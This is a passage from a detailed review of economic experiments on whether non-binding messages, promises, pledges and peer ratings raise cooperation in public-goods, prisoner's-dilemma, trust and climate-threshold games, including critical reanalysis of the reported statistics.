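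In games without punishment, promises did not significantly raise contributions compared with either bare numbers or silence. (The introduction to the 2004 working paper suggests that they did, but the paper's tests do not support this.) In games where a student could pay 25 cents to take a dollar from another student, groups that could make promises gave and earned more than groups in any of the other five conditions. In the published 2009 article, Bochet and Putterman report that the threat of punishment reduced false signals, but that the reduction was large enough to make groups better off only when they could send promises.

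Even this result is tentative, because each condition with numbers or promises had only 11 groups. The fairest comparison is between groups that had numbers, promises and punishment and groups that had only numbers and punishment. The evidence of a difference between them is stronger for earnings (p = 0.02) than for contributions (p = 0.09), and these are two of 30 comparisons among the six conditions.

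Bochet and Putterman estimate that the students punished a broken promise by about 4 dollars more than they would have punished the low contribution alone. A student who promised 10 dollars and gave nothing while the others gave 10 each would gain 6 dollars, because she would keep her 10 but lose the 4 that contributing it would have returned to her. The estimates imply that she would then lose nearly 9 dollars to punishment. With penalties this large, the experiment no longer tests promises without enforcement.

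Punishment became more useful when combined with announcements because students could threaten fines for free, and a threat that worked saved both sides the cost of a real fine. In the version with numbers and punishment, students could announce possible fines along with possible contributions. For each dollar of threatened fines, students who had not announced the highest contribution in their group raised their number by about 36 cents.

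Groups that broke more promises early on gave much less later, an estimated 2.55 dollars less per dollar of broken promises. But this estimate again pools groups that could punish with groups that could not. Those that could punish had a financial reason to keep promises and gave more anyway, so the estimate probably exaggerates the harm from broken promises.

### One person's message

Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009), in *Leading by Words*, took the opposite approach and allowed written messages but no replies. In each group of four, one randomly chosen student could type a message to the other three, so members couldn't exchange promises. As at Brown, the groups stayed together for ten periods and each token given paid 0.4 to every member, but here students had 25 tokens per period.

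Silent groups gave 57% of their tokens at the start and 19% at the end, much like those at Brown. Groups that received one message before the first period gave 90% at the start and still gave 83% in period 9. Groups that received a message before every period did about the same. In each of the two versions with messages, 10 of the 18 groups gave everything in all of the first nine periods.

The effect did not depend on there being later periods. In a separate test where students made only one decision, a message raised the average contribution from 6.9 to 14.6 tokens. That test had only 32 students in each condition, and the main analysis treats them as independent even though the four members of a group had all read the same message. Koukoumelis and colleagues report that they reached the same conclusion using group averages.

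The messages seldom contained promises. When the sender could write before every period, only two of the 18 opening messages included one. Most senders proposed a specific contribution and stressed that everyone should make it, and they often calculated what each player would earn. In nearly all the groups that gave everything from the start, the sender proposed the full 25 tokens and urged everyone to contribute that amount. This link doesn't prove that any particular argument raised contributions, because senders chose their own arguments and a clear message may partly reflect a clear-headed group member.

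A sender could also undo the effect by giving less than he had proposed. After one sender did this, his group recovered and gave everything for three periods, but contributions collapsed when he did it again.

It is surprising that one person's message had such a large effect when numbers from four people had none. The two experiments used different students and instructions, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap, because the incentives were the same and the groups that couldn't communicate behaved alike. The message writers said what all four players should give and why, whereas each number indicated only what one player might give.

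### Words against deeds

In several games, including a prisoner's dilemma, Duffy and Feltovich studied how listeners weigh a speaker's announcement and her past behaviour. Players met a different partner in each of ten rounds. One member of each pair, the sender, signalled which action she intended to take. The other, the receiver, saw this signal and what the sender had done in the previous round. In a second version, the receiver also saw what the sender had signalled in that round, and so could tell whether she had lied.

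The table shows how often players cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. It also includes results from an earlier experiment by the same two economists, which used the same games but gave receivers one piece of information or none.

| What the receiver saw | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% |
| The sender's announcement | 40% |
| The sender's previous action | 40% |
| Both | 35% |
| Both, and the sender's previous announcement | 39% |

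Players cooperated more with one signal than with none, but a second signal did not increase cooperation further. Duffy and Feltovich explain that the effect of two signals depended on whether they agreed. Players cooperated about as much as with a single signal when the announcement matched the previous action, but about as little as with no signal when the two conflicted.

Senders who said they would cooperate were more honest here than in Charness's prisoner's dilemma, where nine in ten such announcements were false. When receivers could see both the announcement and the sender's previous action, senders cooperated after 176 of 392 announcements of cooperation (45%). A likely reason for the difference is that the next partner would see what they had done. The previous action still predicted cooperation better than the announcement did, since senders who had cooperated with their last partner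 cooperated again 62% of the time.

In the second version, an announcement of cooperation was much more reliable when the sender had a record of honesty. Among senders who announced cooperation again, those who had kept their word the previous time cooperated in 152 of 179 cases, while those who had defected did so in only 7 of 93. In the final round, when no later partner would see the result, the first group's cooperation rate fell from 85% to 70%.

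Receivers made only partial use of this. They cooperated with the most reliable senders just 43% of the time, no more often than with senders who had announced in the previous round that they would defect, did so, and now promised to cooperate. Only 14 of these 53 senders kept that promise. Receivers may have given them too much credit for their earlier honesty, but the counts are small, and Duffy and Feltovich could not confirm statistically that receivers took earlier announcements into account.

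These results are more encouraging than Wilson and Sell's because cooperation was higher with either kind of information than with neither. But in this experiment, even the comparison group learned after each round what their partners had done. Each receiver also had to judge only one sender, whereas a member of a larger group has to worry about the least trustworthy person in it.

### When actions misfire

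Words can also explain a past action. If a fishing crew lands more than it meant to, its neighbours have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, built such accidents into a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 312 people in Nottingham. With probability 1/8, the computer reversed a player's chosen action, and the player's partner saw only the resulting action.

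In some sessions, each player also had to send the message "I chose A" (cooperation) or "I chose B" (defection). Players entered the message on the same screen as their action, so it was a claim about a choice already made, not an advance announcement. After each period, the two players had a 7/8 chance of meeting again.

Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave her partner 4 points in the high-return version or 3 in the low-return version. Suppose both players cooperate until either one's action comes out as defection, and then defect for good. In the high-return version, the expected total $V$ from following this rule solves

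$$V = 1.75 + \tfrac{7}{8}\left(\tfrac{49}{64}\,V + \tfrac{15}{64}\times 2\right).$$

In a period when both players try to cooperate, each earns 1.75 points on average, allowing for accidents. Cooperation continues if neither action goes wrong by accident, which has probability 49/64. Otherwise the players defect from then on, which is worth 2 points in all. This gives $V = 6.5$. The table compares following the rule throughout with defecting in the first period and following it afterwards.

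| Return to cooperation | What partners can see | Following the rule | Defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Actions only | 6.5 points | 5.4 points |
| Low | Actions only | 3.3 points | 3.5 points |
| Low | True intentions | 7.0 points | 3.3 points |

When the return is low, accidents end cooperation so often that players do better by defecting first. If partners could see each other's true intentions, they would ignore accidents, and cooperating would earn players twice as much as defecting. Honest messages could therefore do the most good in the low-return version.

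In the high-return version, messages raised cooperation from 47% to 60% in the first period and from 33% to 44% over all periods. In the low-return version, cooperation was lower with messages, falling from 39% to 28% in the first period and from 25% to 21% over all periods, although both declines could be due to chance.

Most messages were true, matching the player's choice 78% of the time in the high-return version and 68% in the low-return version. The least reliable messages were the ones that mattered most, in which a player whose action came out as defection claimed to have chosen cooperation. Players who had defected deliberately had an incentive to make this claim, and it was true only 24% of the time in the high-return version and 8% in the low-return version.

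Partners' responses to these excuses depended on the player's record. In the high-return version, if a player had cooperated and said so two periods earlier, then defected in the last period but claimed to have chosen cooperation, her partner chose to cooperate 52% of the time. If she had made the same excuse in both periods, her partner chose to cooperate 16% of the time. In the low-return version, the figures were 31% and 7%. Arechar and colleagues conclude that cheap talk helps in repeated games only where people already have a selfish reason to cooperate.

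### An informative number and an effective one

A statement is informative if it helps listeners predict what the speaker will do. To protect a shared resource, it must also change what the listeners do, which is much harder. In Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma with both signals, senders cooperated 36% of the time. Those who announced cooperation did so 45% of the time, and those who announced defection 14% of the time, so the announcements were informative. But a player in the 60-token game who holds back only if she is at least 62.5% sure that the others will too would not change her choice on learning that the chance is 45% instead of 36%. In a group of four she would have to trust three people, and if each independently had a 45% chance of cooperating, all three would do so only 9% of the time.

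A sender's good record can make an announcement believable enough for a conditional cooperator to cooperate. The senders who cooperated 85% of the time had such a record, but most of their receivers still defected, because a player who would rather exploit a partner's cooperation will defect even when sure of it.

The messages in *Leading by Words* were effective although they revealed little about what their senders planned to do. They gave the group one amount to aim for and a reason to choose it, which helps people who are willing to cooperate but unsure what the others intend. By contrast, a student who types "10" may mean that she will give 10, that she will do so if the others do, or only that she would like them to. None of these experiments compared a bare number from one player with the same number in a sentence proposing it for everyone. That comparison would show how much of the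 difference comes from the words.

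## Promises to take less from a shared resource

A player who promises to take less will find it harder to deny having made a commitment than one who only announces a number, but can still earn more by breaking the promise. Whether such promises protect a resource therefore depends on why people keep them when no one can enforce them.

Economists have used two-player games to test two explanations for why people keep promises. One is that people feel guilty about disappointing someone who is counting on them, in which case a promise should stop influencing the person who made it once the others no longer believe it. The other is that people feel a duty to keep their word whatever anyone expects, so they might still keep a promise after some disappointment.

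### Guilt at disappointing someone

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied a game in which player A decides whether to trust player B. If A doesn't trust B, each gets \$5. If she does, B can either keep \$14 and leave her nothing, or roll a die. If B rolls, B gets \$10, and A gets \$12 if the die doesn't show a 1 and nothing if it does, which averages \$10. The experimenters never tell A which option B chose.

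Suppose B's guilt grows with the amount by which he thinks he has disappointed A. Let $\tau$ be the chance of rolling that he thinks she expects. If he doesn't roll, he believes he has left her $10\tau$ dollars short. If each dollar of her disappointment bothers him as much as losing $\gamma$ dollars, he rolls when

$$14 - 10\,\gamma\tau < 10, \qquad \text{that is, when } \gamma\tau > 0.4.$$

If B thinks A sees a 40% chance that he will roll, he rolls only if $\gamma$ is above 1. Promising to roll lowers this threshold by raising what he thinks she expects of him. If he thinks his promise has raised her expectation to 80%, a $\gamma$ above 0.5 is enough.

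Students in Santa Barbara kept such promises fairly often. Without messages, 44% of Bs rolled. When B could first write A a message, 67% rolled, and the share of pairs in which A went in and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. Messages from A to B had no such effect. In a version where staying out paid each player \$7, messages from B raised the share who rolled from 25% to 49%. Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who made a promise rolled, compared with 33% of those who could have made one but didn't.

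Bs who rolled thought that As expected more of them, as the guilt explanation predicts. In the \$5 version with messages from B, those who rolled put the As' expectation at 73% on average, compared with 45% for those who didn't. But a B who has decided to roll may assume that other people can guess this, in which case his decision shapes his belief rather than the reverse.

The effect of promises on beliefs also looks too small to explain the 46-point gap in behaviour. Bs who had promised put the As' expectation at 63%, and the other Bs put it at 55%. The measure is rough, though, because Bs guessed the average expectation of all the As who went in, not their own partner's, and this could hide part of the effect.

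### Duty to one's own word

To test whether people keep promises out of guilt or duty, an experimenter needs to compare people who face the same expectations but have not all made the promise themselves. Vanberg (2008) did this in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* by switching partners. Students in Jena chatted in pairs, and then one of each pair was chosen at random to make a decision. She could take €14 and leave her partner with nothing, or roll a die, which paid her €10 and her partner an average of €10. During the chat, most students had promised each other that they would roll.

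Before the decision, Vanberg gave half of the deciders a new partner from another pair. Deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but partners didn't know whether they had been switched. A new partner who had received a promise from someone else therefore expected as much as the original partner. If only guilt mattered, deciders should have treated the two alike.

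In *Promises and Partner-Switch*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021) later ran the same test with 226 students in Rome. They used the original game, in which A decides whether to trust and only B can send a message. The table shows how often deciders rolled in each experiment.

| The decider's partner | Jena, decider had promised | Jena, decider had not promised | Rome, decider had promised | Rome, decider had not promised |
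|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person she had written to | 73% | 52% | 74% | 29% |
| A new person with somebody else's promise | 54% | 54% | 70% | 31% |
| A new person with no promise | 52% | 56% | 59% | 39% |

In Jena, deciders who had made a promise rolled 73% of the time for the person they had promised, but no more often for a stranger than people who had made no promise. They guessed that a stranger who had received someone else's promise expected nearly the same as the person they had promised themselves, so guilt over disappointing those expectations can't explain the difference. In Rome, deciders who had made a promise rolled about as often for a stranger who had received someone else's promise as for the person they had promised. They rolled less often when the partner had received no promise, as the guilt explanation predicts.

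Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the two experiments tested different kinds of promise. The students in Jena exchanged messages before they knew who would decide, so they could make a deal such as "I'll roll if you will". They may have felt bound by that agreement, whereas a B in Rome made a one-sided promise. This explanation is plausible, but the students also came from different countries. Both motives are probably real. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation*, identified three reasons for keeping promises, including a sense of duty that doesn't depend on what the other person expects.

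People who share a resource both make and receive promises, so their situation is closer to the Jena experiment. If its result also applies to fisheries, fishers who agree on a catch limit at a meeting will feel some duty to each other but none to fishers who did not attend.

In the bottom row for Rome, those who had promised rolled 59% of the time and those who hadn't 39%, even though nobody had promised the new partner anything. People who make promises therefore seem to be more cooperative to begin with. An experiment that only compares promisers with non-promisers will overstate the effect of promising.

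The wording of a promise may also matter. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), players could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and they behaved much as they did when they couldn't send messages. Experiments with shared resources have mostly used ready-made promises.

### Ten periods of accumulating damage

In *Binding Contracts, Non-Binding Promises and Social Feedback*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2020) tested a ready-made promise in a game where overuse does lasting damage. Five students at ETH Zurich played together for ten periods. In each period, every student divided 100 units of money between Asset A, which returned 35%, and Asset B, which returned 5%. Asset A represents the shared resource. Each unit put into it cost every member of the group 0.02 units in that period and every later one. Asset B did no damage, so the amount a student put there measures their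 restraint.

The paper's formula for the damage does not match the game that the students played. It sets the cost to each player in period $t$ at

$$C_t = 0.02\,X_t + C_{t-1} + C_{t-2} + \dots + C_1,$$

where $X_t$ is the group's total investment in A. Because each earlier cost already includes the damage from the periods before it, this formula counts old damage again and again. If everyone put everything into A, the cost would double each period from 10 units to 5,120. The students' instructions listed costs of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. The rule they played under was therefore

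$$C_t = 0.02\,X_t + C_{t-1}.$$

Under this rule, a student who moves one unit from B to A in period $t$ earns an extra 0.30 units and costs each of the five members 0.02 units in that period and every remaining one, which makes $11 - t$ periods in all. Restraint pays the group if

$$5 \times 0.02 \times (11 - t) > 0.30, \qquad \text{that is, if } t < 8.$$

Restraint benefits the group in periods 1 to 7, breaks even in period 8 and loses money in periods 9 and 10, when too little time remains for the damage to add up. A group does best by holding back completely for seven or eight periods and then putting everything into A, which earns each member 1,080 units. Each member earns 1,050 if the group holds back in all ten periods and 800 if it never does. A student who cares only about her own earnings prefers A in every period, because even in the first one, a unit in A gains her 0.30 and costs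 her only 0.20.

In the promise condition, each student decided at the start whether to promise to put everything into B in all ten periods. Everyone could see throughout the game who had promised. Other groups could not make promises but saw the same record of each member's past choices. The comparison therefore separates the effect of promises from the effect of seeing past choices.

Of the 60 students who could make promises, 32 did. On average they put 44.3 units into B, less than half of what they had promised. The other 28 put in an average of 24.5, and students in groups that couldn't make promises put in 26.3. Overall, students who could make promises averaged 35.0 units, a third more than those who couldn't, but with 12 groups in each condition the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

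The next table uses Przepiorka and Diekmann's estimates, which come from fitting a straight line to each group's choices over time. The second and third columns follow from the payoffs and cover the rest of the game.

| Period | Own gain from moving 100 units to A | Loss to the other four | Promisers put into B | Non-promisers in the same groups | Groups without promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
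| 1 | 10 | 80 | 78 | 34 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 56 | 56 | 28 | 32 |
| 7 | 22 | 32 | 33 | 21 | 21 |
| 8 | 24 | 24 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| 10 | 28 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The paper reports that groups with promises led groups without them by 20 units in the first period, but that figure is its regression estimate for period 5. The same regression gives a lead of 36 units in period 1, falling to zero by period 10.

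Part of this decline did no harm. The promise covered all ten periods, but restraint in the last two cost the group money, so a student who wanted the best for her group had a good reason to break it then. But about two thirds of the decline had happened by period 7, when restraint still raised the group's earnings.

The temptation also grew steadily. In period 1, a student who moved 100 units to A gained 10, and the others lost 80. By period 7, she gained 22 and they lost 32. Someone who dislikes harming others would find her promise easier to break as the game went on. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in a second experiment with the same payoffs and no promises, restraint held steady or rose for the first six periods.

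Disappointment with the other group members probably contributed. When the other four had together put 100 more units into A, a student put about 8 fewer into B in the next period. Przepiorka and Diekmann think this figure understates conditional cooperation because it leaves out what students already expected. Promisers had reason to be wary from the start. If each student promises with a probability of 53%, all five members will promise in only 4% of groups, and a typical promiser could see that about two of the other four had declined to promise.

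The fading fits the guilt explanation better than a strict duty to keep one's word, because students who saw promises being broken could assume that nobody was counting on theirs. But students who felt bound only while others kept their promises would behave the same way, and the experiment didn't measure what students thought the others expected.

It is also unclear how much restraint the promise created, because promisers might have held back anyway, as the results from Rome suggest. If promising had only sorted students into two kinds, the non-promisers would have needed to average about 6 units for their groups to match the 26.3 units of groups without promises. Groups with promises averaged 24.5, so the promise probably did produce some extra restraint. But that difference between conditions could be due to chance, and many more groups would be needed to find out.

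### Ratings that everybody can see

In the second experiment, students rated one another's choices after each period as positive, negative or neutral. Under private feedback, each student saw only the ratings she had received. Under public feedback, everyone's screen showed each student's running score (positive ratings minus negative ones) next to her number. The ratings did not affect earnings.

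| Feedback | Average put into B |
|---|---|
| None | 28.2 |
| Private | 26.6 |
| Public | 44.8 |

Private ratings had no effect on restraint, even though students received an average of 21 negative ratings and 11 positive ones over ten periods. Public ratings raised restraint by more than half, and their effect wore off only in the last three periods, when the group had nothing more to gain from restraint.

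Students could already see one another's choices, so the public score added only what the group thought of them. Przepiorka and Diekmann suggest that students wanted to avoid public shame or enjoyed the status of a high score. Either motive could also affect people in a fishing village where everyone knows everyone else's catch.

The average under public feedback is about the same as the promisers' average in the first experiment, but it covers everyone, not only the half who volunteered. Public judgement of past behaviour therefore looks more useful than a single promise at the start. However, the two results come from different students, and only six groups played under each kind of feedback. Przepiorka and Diekmann did not combine promises with public feedback, so it is unknown whether promises would last longer if others could publicly rate how well people kept them.

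### Pledges from someone with a known record

Goeschl and Soldà's players made a new pledge in every round of the 60-token game. Before that game, all three members of each group had played a version of Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game with other people, for smaller stakes. One of the three had played as B and had sent a ready-made promise to roll. Some of these B players kept the promise, earning 50 cents when they could have had 100, and others broke it. In some groups, but not others, the experimenters told the other two members whether the B player had kept the promise.

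The table shows how many of the 20 available tokens each of the other two members took, averaged over five rounds.

| The third member's earlier promise | Others knew | Others did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 11.84 | 14.24 |
| Broken | 16.49 | 15.69 |

Players who knew they were with a promise-keeper took 2.4 fewer tokens per round than players who were with one but did not know it (p = 0.047). This is more encouraging than Wilson and Sell's finding that a record did not help announcements. It also differs from the result of an earlier public-goods experiment by De Oliveira and colleagues, which, according to Goeschl and Soldà, showed no benefit from telling players whether their group contained cooperators.

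The two players who held back gained nothing from their own restraint. Each gave up 24 cents by taking 2.4 fewer tokens, and received 24 cents from the 4.8 extra tokens they left in the pool together. The promise-keeper also received 24 cents, without giving up anything. The other two gained only if the promise-keeper held back as well.

The evidence for this benefit is weaker than it looks from the p-value. Among players who didn't know whether the third member of their group kept promises, those with a promise-keeper took 12.29 tokens in the first round and those with a promise-breaker took 14.89. All they knew about the third member was his pledge, and adjusting for the pledge reduces the gap only from 2.6 tokens to 2.2. That is about as large as the 2.1-token gap in the same round between players with a known promise-keeper and players with an unknown one. If a gap of that size can appear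 between groups with almost the same information, chance could account for a good part of the benefit too.

Players who knew their group included a promise-breaker took 0.8 tokens more than players who didn't know, a difference that is not statistically significant. Goeschl and Soldà conclude that a bad reputation doesn't reduce cooperation, but only 26 groups had a known promise-breaker and 35 had an unknown one. Given the standard errors, the true increase could be two or three tokens. Players who didn't know were also already taking nearly 16 of their 20 tokens, so their cooperation could not have fallen much further.

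### How much a pledge changes

For each extra token that the third member pledged to take, each of the other two took about 0.2 more tokens. The best evidence comes from the first round, because everyone pledged simultaneously, so the third member couldn't have been reacting to the others, and the others had not yet seen him take anything. The pledge itself probably caused the response, which suggests that people take some notice of an announced number even though it isn't binding.

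The response is small, however. If the third member lowers his pledge by one token, the other two together leave 0.4 more tokens in the pool, which earns him 2 cents, but honoring the lower pledge costs him 5 cents. A selfish player therefore does best to announce 0 and take 20, although he gains little from the lie.

Most players didn't lie on that scale, but they didn't promise to take much less either. On average, promise-keepers exceeded their pledges by 1.74 tokens and promise-breakers by 3.06.

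| Third member | Average pledge | Average taken | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had kept the earlier promise | 11.0 | 12.7 | 1.74 |
| Had broken the earlier promise | 13.0 | 16.1 | 3.06 |

Over all five rounds, the difference in overshoot between promise-keepers and promise-breakers could be due to chance. The difference was clearer in the last two rounds, when promise-keepers overshot by 1.85 tokens and promise-breakers by 4.07 (p = 0.034). This fits the earlier example of the free rider who waits until late in the game to cheat.

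The pledges were fairly honest partly because keeping them required little restraint. A conditional cooperator who hears that another player plans to take 11 of 20 tokens has little restraint to match. The estimated response implies that if promise-keepers had pledged 0 tokens instead of 11, each of the other two players would have taken only about 2 fewer.

Goeschl and Soldà also report that players took less in response to the same pledge when it came from a known promise-keeper. They read this as a sign that a good record makes pledges more effective. But their estimate rests on the assumption that a pledge of 0 would get the same response whoever made it, so they can't tell whether players trusted promise-keepers' pledges more or took less when playing with promise-keepers, whatever they pledged. If players had trusted the pledges more, their takings should have followed them more closely,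 but the estimates show that takings followed a known promise-keeper's pledge only about half as closely as a known promise-breaker's.

Every group in this experiment made pledges, so the results can't show whether pledging itself protects the pool. A low pledge reduces what others take, but a high pledge increases it, and these effects may cancel out. Takings rose by nearly 0.9 tokens per round, much as cooperation declines in games without announcements. In the 2024 journal version, Goeschl and Soldà conclude that only trustworthy people can use a pledge stage to raise cooperation. To establish that, they would need groups that knew about the third member's record but couldn't make pledges.

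Studies that do include a comparison without pledges have produced conflicting results on non-binding pledges. Goeschl and Soldà cite a 1994 public-goods experiment by Chen and Komorita, in which only binding pledges helped. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Koessler, Page and Dulleck, in which people could pledge 75% of their money and a non-binding pledge worked as well as a binding one. The size of the pledge may partly explain the second result, since 75% is considerably more cooperation than Goeschl and Soldà's players offered. However, both experiments involved giving, and people seem to match others' giving more readily than their restraint.

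### Recommending a limit to others

People can also say how much they think somebody else should take. In *To suggest is to commit?*, Mantilla had Colombian fishers play a common-pool resource game in which they exchanged non-binding recommendations before deciding how much to extract. They mostly followed the recommendation they had sent, and responded to some extent to the one they received. They extracted less when the two recommendations were closer together.

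Mantilla (2014), in *Congruent Behavior without Interpersonal Commitment*, points out that a listener learns from a promise what to expect from the speaker, and from a recommendation what the speaker expects from him. If fishers acted mainly from fear of disappointing others, as the guilt explanation holds, the recommendations they received should have mattered most. Their consistency with their own advice looks more like a wish to live up to what they had said, even though they had promised nothing. It may also have a simpler cause, since a fisher who already plans to take little is likely to recommend the same to his neighbour.

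## Pledges under review and offers that depend on others

Economists use the phrase "pledge and review" for two different arrangements. In one, everybody announces an amount, the others comment on or grade it, and each person then does as she likes. In the other, the players vote on the whole set of pledges, which becomes binding if they all approve. Researchers have presented both as models of the Paris Agreement. A grade doesn't change anyone's earnings, so a graded pledge is still cheap talk, whereas a vote changes the incentives because a player can refuse to hold back unless the others do.

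### A target and a risk of losing everything

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and his co-authors published a game about dangerous climate change that several later experiments adapted. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, they all lose their remaining money with a probability they know from the start.

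An equal share of the target is €20, or €2 a round. In *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel summarise how often Milinski's groups succeeded at each level of risk.

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Expected earnings if nobody pays | Earnings if everyone pays €2 a round | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 50% |
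| 50% | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0% |

Unlike in the 60-token pool, free riding isn't a dominant strategy in this game. If the risk is 90% and the other five players will pay €100 between them, the sixth keeps €20 for certain by paying the last €20, but can expect only €4 if she pays nothing. She would still prefer the others to pay more than their share, and if she expects them to fall far short of it, she should pay nothing.

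These incentives are closer to those of the stag hunt, where messages worked almost perfectly, than to those of the prisoner's dilemma, where messages were nearly useless. Pledges that work in a threshold game may therefore be much less effective in a fishery that declines gradually.

### Pledges among unequal players

Tavoni and colleagues used the version with a 50% risk and added both inequality and pledges. They fixed what their 240 students in Magdeburg paid in the first three rounds. In equal groups, everyone paid €2 a round. In unequal groups, three players paid €4 a round and the other three paid nothing, which left the "poor" players with €28 each and the "rich" ones with €40 each. Every group then had €36 in the account and needed another €84.

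In half of the groups, each player announced after round 3 how much she would pay over the remaining seven rounds. The players then saw whether these amounts would be enough to reach the target. They made new announcements after round 7.

| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

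Across equal and unequal groups, 13 of 20 succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. If pledges had no effect, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about 11% of the time. Carlsson, Ek and Lange, in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, also found that non-binding pledges made groups more likely to reach a threshold. The improvement was greatest when success depended on the smallest contribution in the group rather than on the total.

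Players in the unequal groups kept closely to their pledges. On average, a group pledged €71 for the last seven rounds and paid €72. But in the 60-token game, even players with a record of keeping promises took more than they had pledged. The target probably explains much of the difference, because a player who pays less than she pledged may lose the rest of her savings.

Pledges may also have kept groups from giving up. Twelve of the 40 groups had almost stopped paying by the end of round 7, and eight of these could not make pledges. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) similarly reports that, in another game of this type, communication helped cooperative players persevere after their group had fallen behind but had no effect on genuine free riders.

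Unequal players also had to agree on how to divide the remaining €84. If each poor player pays €$p$ more and each rich player €$r$, the group reaches the target exactly when $p + r = 28$. Giving up is worth €14 on average to a poor player, who has an even chance of keeping €28, and €20 to a rich one. Success leaves them with $28 - p$ and $40 - r$. Neither does worse than by giving up as long as

$$14 \le r \le 20.$$

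If each rich player pays €14, everyone pays €2 a round from then on, but the poor players gain nothing on average from success. If each rich player pays €20, everyone pays the same total over the game, but the rich players gain nothing on average from success.

The players disagreed about which division was fair. After the game, 95% of the poor players and 72% of the rich players said the rich should have paid €3 a round. In successful groups, rich and poor players each paid €20 on average over the whole game. In groups that kept trying but failed, the rich paid €16 and the poor €21. Pledges could help by exposing such a disagreement while players still have time to settle it.

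### Grades for pledges and contributions

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, let players grade one another in a game with a stronger temptation to free ride. Each of the five group members had 5 black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Each contributed chip of either colour paid every member 5 cents. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 reduced the risk of this loss by two percentage points, so contributing all 100 chips eliminated it.

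Beyond the 50th chip, each red chip contributed gives every player 45 cents, which is the 5-cent payment plus 2% of €20. The group gains €2.25 in total, but the contributor gives up €1 and so loses 55 cents overall. A player who cares only about money therefore keeps all her red chips, whatever the others do.

The players first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal became the target. They then made individual pledges and contributed chips in two stages. In three of the four conditions, they also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). They gave these grades, which had no effect on earnings, after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end.

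Players proposed targets about 13 chips higher when they knew that grading would follow the pledges or the final contributions. Pledges also rose somewhat in all three conditions with grades, but contributions did not clearly rise in any of them. The largest increase in contributions, 19%, occurred when grading came at the end, and it reduced the average risk of loss from 84% to 62%. With only ten groups in each of the two conditions compared, chance could explain that increase (p = 0.11).

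The timing of the review affected how players graded one another. They gave better grades for higher pledges when they had only pledges to judge. Between the two stages, they judged contributions and ignored pledges. At the end, if two players had contributed the same amount, the one who had pledged more got the worse grade. An early review therefore gives players a reason to pledge large amounts even if they don't intend to contribute them. In a late review, players get worse grades for breaking pledges, which also gives them a reason to pledge less.

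Large pledges were common even in groups that did badly. The six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer had pledged 74.5 on average, while the 11 groups that contributed at least 75 had pledged 91.4. The groups differed more in their number of free riders, whom Barrett and Dannenberg define as players who contributed at most five chips in the first stage. The least successful groups averaged 1.66 free riders and the most successful averaged 0.09. When the other players saw free riding in the first stage, they cut their own contributions in the second, and grades did not prevent this.

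People who doubt others' pledges can also protect themselves. *The Role of Non-Binding Pledges in Social Dilemmas with Mitigation and Adaptation* (McEvoy, Haller and Blanco, 2022) studies pledges in a setting with both mitigation (reducing a danger for everyone) and adaptation (preparing to live with it). For example, a coastal town that doubts other towns' pledges to cut emissions can build a sea wall. The town then has less to gain from the common effort, so even a believable pledge may come too late to change what it does.

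### Pledging before the cost is known

A fishing crew may promise to stay in port next month without knowing what fish will sell for then. Koch and Lange (2026), in *Making and breaking promises*, studied this kind of uncertainty with students in Hamburg, in groups of four. Each student made one non-binding pledge and then played five rounds, contributing up to 20 units in each. Each unit gave every member 0.5 points and cost the contributor either 0.6 or 1.8 points.

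A student who contributes a unit at the low cost loses 0.1 points, and the group as a whole gains 1.4. At the high cost, the student loses 1.3 points and the group as a whole gains only 0.2. In some groups all four members had the same cost, while in others two had the low cost and two the high cost. Some students learned the costs before pledging and others only afterwards. In half of the groups, students also graded one another's pledges and contributions. The table shows averages per student and round.

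| Costs within the group | When students learned them | Pledge, without and with review | Contribution, without and with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Before pledging | 12.9 and 13.6 | 11.6 and 12.8 |
| Unequal | Before pledging | 13.4 and 12.9 | 9.0 and 11.8 |
| Equal | After pledging | 12.4 and 14.3 | 10.3 and 13.7 |
| Unequal | After pledging | 12.2 and 13.1 | 10.6 and 11.9 |

Without review, students who didn't yet know their costs pledged cautiously, much like students who knew their costs would be high. Review led the students who didn't know their costs to pledge more. When everyone in the group turned out to have the same cost, contributions rose too, by 3.4 units. In unequal groups, contributions rose by only about 1.3 units, an increase that could be due to chance. Koch and Lange conclude that when costs are uncertain at the time of pledging, review helps only groups whose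 members face equal costs.

That conclusion may be too strong. Only 15 unequal groups played each version, so the margin of error on the 1.3-unit increase is about 3 units, and the true effect could be as large as in equal groups. Review also raised contributions in unequal groups whose members knew their costs before pledging.

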